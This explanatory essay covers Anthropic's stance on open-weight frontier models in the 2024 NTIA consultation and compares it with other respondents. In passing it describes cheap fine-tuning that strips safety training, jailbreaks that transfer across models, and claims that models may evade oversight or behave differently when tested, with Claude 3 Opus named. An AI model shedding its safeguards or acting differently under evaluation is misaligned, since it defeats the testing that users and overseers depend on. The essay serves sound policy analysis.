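# Anthropic's 2024 submission to the NTIA on the risks of open-weight frontier models

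## What did the NTIA ask in 2024, and why does releasing a model's weights matter?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public what the government should do about powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded in March. OpenAI, Meta and a few hundred others also responded, and the NTIA reported to the president in July. Much of the respondents' disagreement follows from technical facts about weights.

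### Weights, open and closed

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, an algorithm runs the model on huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. In a press release on 21 February 2024, the NTIA described the finished weights as "distillations of knowledge" that govern how a model behaves.

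Training a model is expensive, but anyone who has a copy of its weights gets the result of that spending for free. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training the Llama 2 series, which Meta released in 2023, at around $6 million (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost for leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which is small enough to copy onto a portable drive.

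The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users access the model through a website or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. The term covers only the weights, and most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. Developers can also choose something in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

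### What a developer gives up

A hospital that uses a closed model to summarise doctors' notes has to send those notes to servers run by the developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, the hospital can do the work on its own machines and keep patient data on site. Kapoor and colleagues name healthcare as a field where this matters, and so does the NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation. But the same privacy also hides misuse from the developer. The developer of a closed model can watch for accounts that produce phishing emails by the thousand and shut them down, but nobody can do that for a model on a private computer. Developers could still arrange some monitoring of very large models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres and the companies that host them know which models they are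 serving.

The hospital can also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on a smaller set of examples. This could teach it the hospital's abbreviations and note formats for far less than the original training cost. Developers usually train chat models to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove such safeguards cheaply.

The hospital can then give its adapted model to a small clinic that has no engineers, though it should first check that the model does not reproduce patients' records. Someone who has removed the safeguards can share that version just as easily, so one skilled person can supply any number of unskilled ones. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as a demonstration that limits on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. The French company Mistral published its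 model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are released. This helps the hospital, which can test a model on its own notes and then keep using exactly that model indefinitely, whereas developers of closed models change and retire theirs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as a benefit of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its analysis of July 2026. It becomes a problem when somebody finds a dangerous use that the developer did not foresee. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model. If the weights are open, the developer can ask Hugging Face, a site where people share models, to take down the file, and can publish a better version, but the copies already in circulation work as before. Pre-release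 testing therefore matters far more for open-weight models, because the company cannot correct a misjudgement after release, as it can to some extent with a closed model.

Open weights also let academics, non-profits and individuals without a model of their own examine a model's internal workings, which they cannot see through an API, and let smaller companies build products on it. Kapoor and colleagues add a political benefit, since open weights let others decide what behaviour is acceptable, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this alone. They also note limits to these benefits. For example, a researcher needs the training data as well as the weights to trace a model's biases to their source.

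The balance of benefits and risks depends heavily on how capable the model is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites that judgement in a passage on the benefits of openness but omits the condition about capability. The framework is for frontier models, for which that condition is most in doubt.

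### The executive order

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. In section 4.6, a short section on open weights, Biden wrote that publishing the weights of powerful models could greatly help innovation but could also create "substantial security risks", for example because people can strip out a model's safeguards. He directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, to consult the public and then send him a report with policy recommendations within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

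Section 4.6 concerns "dual-use foundation models", and the order has its own definition of these, which the Federal Register printed in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Such a model

- has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (that is, without people labelling the examples);
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can be put to use in many different settings;
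- performs at a high level, or would do so after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such dangers. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

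The wording about easy modification is important for open weights because a model that refuses to help with a weapon still meets the definition if a little fine-tuning would make it help. Under the order, safeguards do not take a model outside the definition. The size threshold is harder to defend. The NTIA read it as 10 billion parameters, but acknowledged that many highly capable open models were smaller and that newer small models could match older large ones.

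The same order set a separate threshold, based on computing power, that readers sometimes confuse with this one. Section 4.2 required developers to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences), whether or not they published the weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the general threshold. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct.

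### The request for comment

The NTIA announced its consultation on 21 February 2024 and published the formal request in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February. Respondents had thirty days, until 27 March, to answer nine questions and about forty sub-questions, and could skip any of them.

The NTIA's first question was what "open" and "widely available" should mean, including whether a model becomes widely available at some number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. The agency also asked for estimates of how long an open model takes to match a closed one, and of how that interval would change. The second and third questions were about the risks and benefits of open models compared with closed ones, and the fourth was about other components developers might publish, such as training data. The fifth covered technical matters, including which tests could reveal the risks of releasing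 a given model's weights and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation. The sixth dealt with licences, competition and the lessons of open-source software.

The NTIA raised most of the policy issues in its seventh question. It asked what part the US government should play in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights, whether sites like Hugging Face should host models that fall short of safety standards, and whether companies could use set procedures, such as "responsible capability scaling policies", to decide how available a model should be. In its eighth question, it asked how to make plans that would survive changes in the technology, and whether 10²⁶ operations was a useful threshold in the long term. The ninth question was for anything the NTIA had missed.

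By the NTIA's count of 5 April 2024, 332 written comments came in. All are public.

### Marginal risk

The NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other "information resources". This is a question about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other existing technology already create. For example, a model that gives instructions for poisoning someone adds little risk if the same instructions can be found in a library.

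In a hypothetical test, novices take an exam of 100 questions on a dangerous laboratory technique. Those with only a search engine answer 40 correctly. Those who also have a closed model, which refuses most of the questions, answer 46, and those who have an open model without its safeguards answer 60. The open model's uplift over the search engine is 20 points, but the marginal contribution of open weights is only 14, because the closed model already provides 6. If a trick circulating online gets the closed model to answer as well, and its users then score 58, the open model's marginal contribution falls to 2 points even though the model itself hasn't changed. Much of the argument over open weights is about which of these baselines is realistic.

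Exam scores alone are not enough to estimate risk, which also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and what other obstacles they would face, such as the need for equipment and practical skill.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so on that test the new model added almost nothing to what was already available. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, so it did not treat a close match on one test as decisive.

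There was very little evidence of this sort at the time of the consultation. Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper came out the day after the request for comment, examined seven studies of different misuses and found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six. (Some of the 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models.) Their own preliminary estimates differed sharply between misuses. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people had already fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and the safeguards that closed developers can enforce were easy to get round in open models. They judged it low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the same models.

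The judgement about vulnerabilities reflects the time when it was made. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This finding shows what an open model can do, but estimating the marginal risk would also require results from closed models.

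Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method covers only known kinds of harm and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. The NTIA adopted the general idea behind it and later turned it into a three-part test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add to that from closed ones.

### The models of March 2024

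The best models at the time were closed. On 27 March, the day comments were due, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4 for the first time on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. A new version of GPT-4 was back in first place by 12 April, and The Decoder later retitled its article *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

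The NTIA's request named Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as publishers of large open models. Some of these companies kept their strongest models closed. SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter, describes the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier, though it did not reach it. Respondents' concerns about open weights at the frontier were therefore mainly about models that nobody had yet released.

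Later estimates put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models' scores on a general index and finds that DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024, 9.8 months after Anthropic released Opus. On its own index, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. For cyber skills alone, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI measured six to seven months that October.

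## What position did Anthropic take on open-weight models?

No copy of Anthropic's submission was available for this account, which instead reconstructs the company's position from other documents it published between 2023 and 2026. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 326 distinct comments in the consultation, 30 of them from firms, and described those of OpenAI and Databricks but none from Anthropic. Anthropic is also not among the twelve companies in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, but neither is OpenAI, which did comment, so Anthropic's absence doesn't show that it stayed out. Whether Anthropic filed a comment, and what it wrote, can be checked in docket NTIA-2023-0009 on regulations.gov.

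The closest substitute for the submission is Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, a post published on 25 March 2024, two days before comments were due. Most of the post is about testing in general, and only one passage is about open weights. It does not follow the NTIA's questions, so Anthropic may have told the agency more or put its position differently.

### Anthropic's statements in 2023

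In June 2023, Anthropic submitted its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) to an earlier NTIA consultation on how to hold AI developers accountable. The comment belongs to a different docket (NTIA-2023-0005) but is easy to confuse with the 2024 submission. In it, Anthropic asked the government to fund research towards a risk threshold and then require tests of all models against it. Developers could deploy a model below the threshold under existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and the safety measures were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted the law to require outside red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, before the release of any advanced system.

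None of the comment's main recommendations treats open-weight models separately, but a duty to halt deployment works better for closed models because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The next month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He added that Anthropic had fine-tuned its models to be less likely to answer potentially harmful requests about biology. Anyone who has a model's weights can undo that kind of safeguard, so his concern applies more strongly to open-weight models.

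Later in 2023 Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, under which it tests its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and deploys only those that pass. These commitments mainly concern future versions of Claude and bind only Anthropic. By March 2024 Anthropic considered such policies insufficient, because each private company was still judging its own models.

### The post of March 2024

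Anthropic began its passage on open weights with their benefits. It said that much of the progress in AI had come from openly published research and models, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also said that open systems had made computing more secure, because more people could experiment with them and find their weaknesses. Anthropic did not mention the hospital's reasons for wanting open weights, such as keeping its data on site.

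Anthropic believed that "the vast majority of AI systems today (perhaps even all of them)" were safe to release openly. Taken literally, "all of them" includes Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model, which it had launched as a closed model earlier that month. If that model was also safe to release openly, Anthropic did not need to keep it closed for safety reasons.

Anthropic was concerned about later frontier models. It said that if more capable models could do serious harm or cause catastrophic accidents, developers would have to change what they released openly at the frontier. It described the question of whether models could do such harm as a "key and unresolved point".

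Anthropic then compared what the developers of closed and open-weight models would have to do if they found that a model was capable of a serious misuse. The developer of a closed model could add classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block attempts at the misuse. It could also let only identified customers fine-tune the model, under contracts that forbade the misuse. A developer who wanted to publish the weights would need to train the model to refuse, and then make it resist any attempt to fine-tune the refusals away. Anthropic acknowledged that this would be very costly but thought it necessary. It also suggested that AI developers experiment with advance warnings of a release, like those that security researchers give before they disclose a software flaw.

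Anthropic wanted independent bodies to decide what counts as too dangerous. It wrote that it was "not an impartial actor", since it mainly develops proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to say what should be acceptable in open ones. The independent bodies would define "a narrow and serious set of misuses", along with dangerous behaviours by the models themselves, and test both open and closed models for them. Its examples elsewhere in the post were a model that could meaningfully speed up the creation of bioweapons and one that could carry out complex cyberattacks.

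Anthropic proposed testing only the models that took the most computing power to train, in two stages. Developers would first run fast automated tests, designed to risk false alarms rather than miss a danger. If these found a possible problem, experts would examine the model more thoroughly. The testers could be private firms, universities or governments. Anthropic had already hired one such firm, Gryphon Scientific. It expected governments to run only a few of the tests, mainly those on national security, some of which would involve classified knowledge.

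Anthropic asked the government for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), public computing facilities where academics could test frontier models, and work on national security tests. It expected that the law would "ultimately" require some form of third-party testing before wide deployment, but said nobody yet knew what the standards should be. It called this approach "minimal viable policy", arguing that regulations are hard to remove once passed.

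### The argument and its weak points

Anthropic did not set out its case formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Future frontier models may enable serious misuse or cause catastrophic accidents.
2. The developer of a closed model can still block a misuse that comes to light after release. A developer that has published the weights cannot, so the protection has to be in the model itself and has to survive fine-tuning.
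3. Only testing can show which models are this dangerous, and developers should not be the sole judges of their own.
4. Therefore independent bodies should test all frontier models, and nobody should publish the weights of a dangerous one unless its protection would survive fine-tuning.

Anthropic presented its premise about future models as a forecast, which it was. The baseline is a bigger difficulty, because the NTIA had asked about marginal risk and Anthropic wrote mostly about what a model can do. To "speed up" the creation of a weapon means to do better than one would without the model, which is a measure of uplift. In the hypothetical exam described earlier, the open model's uplift was 20 points, but its marginal contribution was 14 points if the closed model's refusals held and 2 if they didn't. It is unclear from Anthropic's post which of these figures should count.

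Anthropic later used the marginal-risk argument to defend itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide in response. According to The Next Web, the company called the order disproportionate because the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A publisher of open weights could make the same argument. Anthropic could reply that its rivals' closed models have monitoring and filters, which a downloaded model lacks, but it would then have to show how much protection these provide.

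The safeguards on closed models don't provide complete protection. The NTIA noted that a method for bypassing the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, and it cited research in which fine-tuning removed GPT-4's protections. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can respond to such attacks. Researchers removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing its performance, and Meta could not restore it in copies that others held.

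A developer might avoid the problem by never teaching the model anything dangerous, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. This is more promising than training a model to refuse, but it isn't certain to work either. In its comment to the NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, an open model for biological design. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final" when the weights are public. A useful test of an open model therefore has to cover what others could add to it at a reasonable cost, as well as what it can do at release. Anthropic similarly observed in a footnote that a third party could fine-tune an open model specifically for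 phishing or hacking.

In its 2023 comment, Anthropic warned that red teamers' failure to get dangerous information out of a model does not prove that the model cannot provide it. If a test misses a danger, the developer cannot correct the mistake once the weights are public, so the same test result can justify releasing a closed model but not an open one. Anthropic wanted the same tests for both kinds of model, but did not say whether an open model should need a wider safety margin to pass.

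Anthropic also did not say what result would count as a failure. It left the threshold to future research in 2023 and to future testers in 2024. That was reasonable for a company that admitted it had an interest in where the threshold was set. But the proposal could turn out to be very permissive or very strict, depending on the threshold chosen.

### Would such a test amount to a ban?

Suppose regulators use the exam from the earlier example and fail any model that enables novices to answer more than 50 of the 100 questions. The closed model passes because its users answer 46. When the trick for getting round its refusals appears, they answer 58 and the model fails, but the developer can block the trick and bring the score back to 46. The open model fails because its users answer 60. Its developer can train it to refuse, but testers can then spend a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning and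 get 60 again, so the developer has no way to comply with the same rule.

Anthropic's condition effectively bans publishing any model that has the dangerous capability until somebody finds a way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, which Anthropic described as something developers might one day have. Models without the capability pass anyway. In March 2024 Anthropic thought that nearly all models, and perhaps all, lacked it, so the condition would have stopped few or none of them. It would stop more as models improve. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than a year, so once closed models pass a fixed limit, the best open models would soon reach it too, and developers could no longer publish them. Smaller and weaker open models would be unaffected.

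Suppose the limit were instead on marginal risk, so that an open model fails only if it adds more than 10 points to what people can already achieve. While the trick works on the closed model, the open model adds 2 points and passes. Once the closed developer blocks the trick, the same open model adds 14 and fails, so the result depends on how well another company protects its product. And if one developer mistakenly publishes a model that scores 60, every later open model with that score adds nothing and passes. A fixed limit avoids both problems, but it may keep blocking new models after the capability is available elsewhere, when blocking them achieves little.

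It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic did not propose banning open weights as a category, but its critics can also fairly say that its test could end open releases at the frontier. Which point matters more depends on how much harm the blocked models would do. If a model would let many more people start a pandemic, its developer having no way to pass the test is not a good reason to allow its release.

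### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in July 2026. According to press reports, some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", which cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

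His main concern was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argued that whether such a government published the weights was irrelevant to this risk, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. His second concern was that models would be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or would pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights potentially carried a higher risk in these cases, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the people who planned such attacks were unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

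Amodei asked for three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Models improve predictably with more computing power, and China makes few advanced chips of its own, so he argued that it could not overtake the US without American ones.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei believed that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
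- **Mandatory safety testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei has denied ever seeking a ban, which is consistent with Anthropic's statements of 2023 and 2024, where the company never asked for a ban on open weights as a category. His denial does not rule out stopping particular models, which the testing proposal would do if the tests were binding. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described him as drawing a narrow line between opposing bans and supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems. Chip controls would also affect open models indirectly, because several of the leading ones come from Chinese companies. Amodei saw it as a benefit that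 the controls would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law.

Much of this, including the demand for mandatory testing, was not new. Anthropic had wanted outside testing before release since 2023, and had said in 2024 that the tests should cover both open and closed models. It had asked for mandatory red teaming in 2023 but was more cautious in 2024, when it expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually. By 2026, Amodei thought there was close to a consensus on mandatory testing.

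The emphasis on China and distillation was new compared with the 2024 post, as was Amodei's list of commercial benefits. He agreed with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses, and give customers more control. He was more doubtful about security than Anthropic had been in 2024, when it credited openness with a long record of making systems more secure. In 2026 he rejected the letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. The two views are compatible if openness favours defenders in software but not in biology, since a company can patch a program much faster than a country can vaccinate its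 population.

Amodei wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing". He also mentioned promising methods for making open models safer, including research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. If such methods worked well enough, the developer in the example above could pass. He did not say what score would be too high, or what should happen to an open model that failed.

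American law could stop an American company from publishing a model, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing an equivalent one. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, which it also has reason to fear. Without such an agreement, the tests would mainly burden American open models, and people planning an attack could use a foreign one.

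## How did Anthropic's position compare with those of OpenAI, Meta and others?

In March 2024, even the respondents most worried about open weights accepted that developers could keep publishing the models that existed then. Respondents disagreed about future models, especially about who would have to prove what before a developer published one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI defended a mixture of open and closed releases, largely by describing its own history. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) said that when it built GPT-2 in 2019, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, it worried that people would use it for phishing. It published a small version first and larger ones later, watching for misuse after each stage, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. This approach would have let OpenAI hold back the larger versions if misuse had appeared, but it could not have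 recalled the smaller ones.

In 2020 OpenAI offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API. It said at the time that selling access would help pay for its research, and that it could change the terms of access if it discovered a harmful use. It later published the weights of some other models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but kept its flagship models closed.

OpenAI's best evidence for this policy was a recent operation with Microsoft against state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that it could disrupt them only because they used models on its servers. The argument is convincing about OpenAI's ability to detect misuse but less convincing about its ability to prevent harm, because OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers or whether they switched to another model. A hacker who can download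 an equally good model loses little when OpenAI closes an account. Monitoring is therefore most useful while closed models are clearly better than open ones, as they were in March 2024.

For future models, OpenAI relied on its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for catastrophic risks. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas, including cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous operation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It promised not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium, and not to train Critical models. OpenAI added that tests of an open-weight model should cover feasible changes others could make to it, such as fine-tuning, and that the model's developer may be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model.

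As an example of the framework in use, OpenAI cited its study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack, which it said had found "no significant marginal risk" beyond what people could already find with a search engine. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* gives a less reassuring interpretation of the same results. Experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly explain them. A small study can easily miss a real effect. If GPT-4 made no difference and the five measures were independent, all five would favour it by chance only one time in 32. The measures were not independent, because the same people produced all the scores, so a chance result was more likely than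 that. The study gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4 had a large effect, but not to conclude that it had none.

OpenAI wanted developers to assess every model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether or not they planned to publish the weights, and to exempt cheaper ones. Anthropic proposed something similar, but wanted independent bodies to do the testing and expected the law to require it eventually. OpenAI described developers assessing their own models, and praised the "voluntary" approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to study and test advanced models.

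The two companies also differed on what to do about an open model that proved dangerous. Anthropic wanted the model's developer to build in protection that would survive fine-tuning, which nobody knew how to do. OpenAI thought the solution might be to strengthen society's defences before release. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and power grid operators could get early access to a model to find their own weaknesses. In the exam example, the open model could never pass the fixed limit, but under OpenAI's approach it might be published once enough other obstacles stood between a good exam score and a working weapon. OpenAI did not say who would decide when the defences were good enough.

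### Meta

Meta (2024) argued mainly from the American national interest. It said that if developers around the world built on American open models, the United States would set the technical standards, spread its values through the technology and have more influence over international rules. It also argued that if the government restricted open models, other countries would supply them instead. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told a reporter that it was "not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). The precedents Meta cited included the export limits on encryption in early web browsers, many of which the government later dropped.

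When the NTIA asked which risks of open weights were most severe, Meta answered that the worst would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries did not. That is a risk of regulation and does not answer the question. On misuse, Meta adopted the marginal-risk test and applied it to phishing. Criminals can write convincing emails without a language model, so Meta recommended defences that work however the email was written, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. The argument is harder to extend to biology, where defences are slow.

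Meta also called the safety of closed models an "illusion", because thieves or insiders could leak the weights before outsiders had any chance to study the model. It conceded that developers can't patch an open model as they would ordinary software, and that it knew of no dependable way to regain control of weights in circulation. Meta agreed with Anthropic on both points but drew a different conclusion, partly because it expected open models to match closed ones anyway.

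Meta did not promise to publish every model. It had withheld Audiobox, an audio model, because people might use it to impersonate others' voices, and it wrote that publishing a model might make no business sense when the next generation could cost more than $1 billion to train. Meta wanted the government to develop common testing standards, but thought it premature to require particular tests and opposed new binding rules for now.

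The national-interest argument has had a mixed record. In July 2026, *Anthropic's lonely island*, published by Axios, described open-weight models as a category "currently dominated by China". Other countries did fill the vacuum, as Clegg predicted, but without any American ban on publishing weights. American companies' decisions to keep their best models closed may have been enough to cause this, though a ban could still have made the American position worse. Rival governments can also use an open American model, so it can give the United States influence but not exclusive use of the technology.

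### Other respondents

When Google submitted its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), it had interests on both sides, having released state-of-the-art closed models (Gemini) and lightweight open ones (Gemma). The Decoder reported that Google saw openness as a spectrum, with the risk depending on the form of release. According to the Open Source Initiative, Microsoft wanted officials to ask open-source developers how a policy would affect them and then adjust the policy to address particular risks.

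Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, objected to treating open models differently from closed ones and said open models make it easier for new companies to compete. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, went further than most in wanting open weights to be allowed even at the frontier. It wanted regulation to apply mainly to whoever deploys a model.

Stanford HAI (2024) published a comment by 21 researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, writing in a personal capacity. Some of them had worked on the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues. The 21 researchers wanted substantial evidence of added risk before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers. The only complete analysis they had found concerned AI-generated sexual images of children, where the added risk was real. Even there, they thought downstream measures, such as better tracing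 of how people use models, might work better than controls on weights. They also warned that making developers liable for other people's misuse would burden developers of open models most, because they have little control over it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the idea of marginal risk but called current models' abilities "a poor proxy" for those of the near future. It asked the government to plan for models that would substantially help someone bring back a virus with pandemic potential or create a new one. The Commerce Department might be able to use export controls to stop a developer from posting weights online. The center recommended preparing narrow controls of this kind but not imposing them yet, and first checking whether similar models would be available from countries the US could not control.

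MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) was the strictest of these comments. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI smarter than humans. It thought developers should publish weights only if they could be confident of causing no significant harm, and that the government should prevent releases that were against the public interest. It thought tests could not provide that confidence, because someone may later find a prompt or fine-tuning method that brings out an ability the testers missed. A model may also behave differently when tested, and MIRI pointed to early signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It still favoured more openness for current models, because outsiders could use them for safety research. It estimated that open models might match the closed models of 2024 by early 2026. DeepSeek V3 caught up with Claude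 3 Opus about a year sooner.

The table sets six of these positions side by side, with Anthropic's taken from its post of March 2024.

| Respondent | Main benefit | Main risk | What should decide | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research progress, better security | Misuse of future frontier models, accidents | Tests by independent bodies | Fund testing, and eventually require it |
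| OpenAI | Research, local use, adaptation | Catastrophic misuse of future models | Developers' own tests, including fine-tuning | Help improve tests, keep policy flexible |
| Meta | American influence and innovation | US restrictions that other countries do not share | Marginal risk, measured by common standards | Minimise restrictions, develop standards |
| Stanford HAI | Innovation, transparency, research | Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | Evidence of marginal risk | Fund research, avoid extra burdens on open models |
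| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Independent study, public health | Pandemics | Tests for two pandemic-related abilities | Prepare narrow export controls |
| MIRI | Safety research by outsiders | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Confidence that release is safe | Prevent harmful releases |

The Stanford and Princeton group and MIRI both thought the evidence was thin, but the group saw this as a reason not to restrict open models, while MIRI saw it as a reason not to publish powerful ones. Which default is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. A government can lift a mistaken restriction, although it can't restore the lost years of research and competition. Nobody can reverse a mistaken release. MIRI's default therefore makes more sense for pandemics, and the Stanford and Princeton group's makes more sense for phishing and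 other misuses where the damage is limited and defences already exist.

### The charge of self-interest

According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, a16z told the NTIA to be especially wary of warnings from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". Anthropic fits that description, since it sells closed models.

Anthropic had tried to answer the charge in its post two days before comments were due. It admitted that it was not impartial and wrote that policies on open models were prone to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. It argued that testers independent of the large companies would reduce this danger, provided the tests were cheap enough for small companies to pass, whereas industry-led groups might favour rules that only large companies could afford to follow. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Independent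 testers would take the decision out of Anthropic's hands, but Anthropic would still gain if the tests stopped its open rivals.

A company's commercial motive is a good reason to look for what it has left out and to check its claims, especially when only the company has the evidence, as with much of OpenAI's account of the hackers. But the motive does not make the claims false. Meta, whose interests favored open weights, agreed with Anthropic that nobody can reliably regain control of weights once they are published. The Johns Hopkins center and MIRI had no models to sell, and both were more willing than OpenAI to consider legal limits on publishing weights, so commercial interest can't fully explain such concerns.

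The same scrutiny should apply to companies that profit from openness. OpenAI listed some of the benefits to them: a better-known brand, easier recruitment, and outside developers who build on their technology. Venture firms invest in start-ups that can use open models without paying to train their own, and Nvidia sells chips that run these models. Meta's claim that open models serve the national interest needs as much checking as Anthropic's claim that some future ones could endanger the public.

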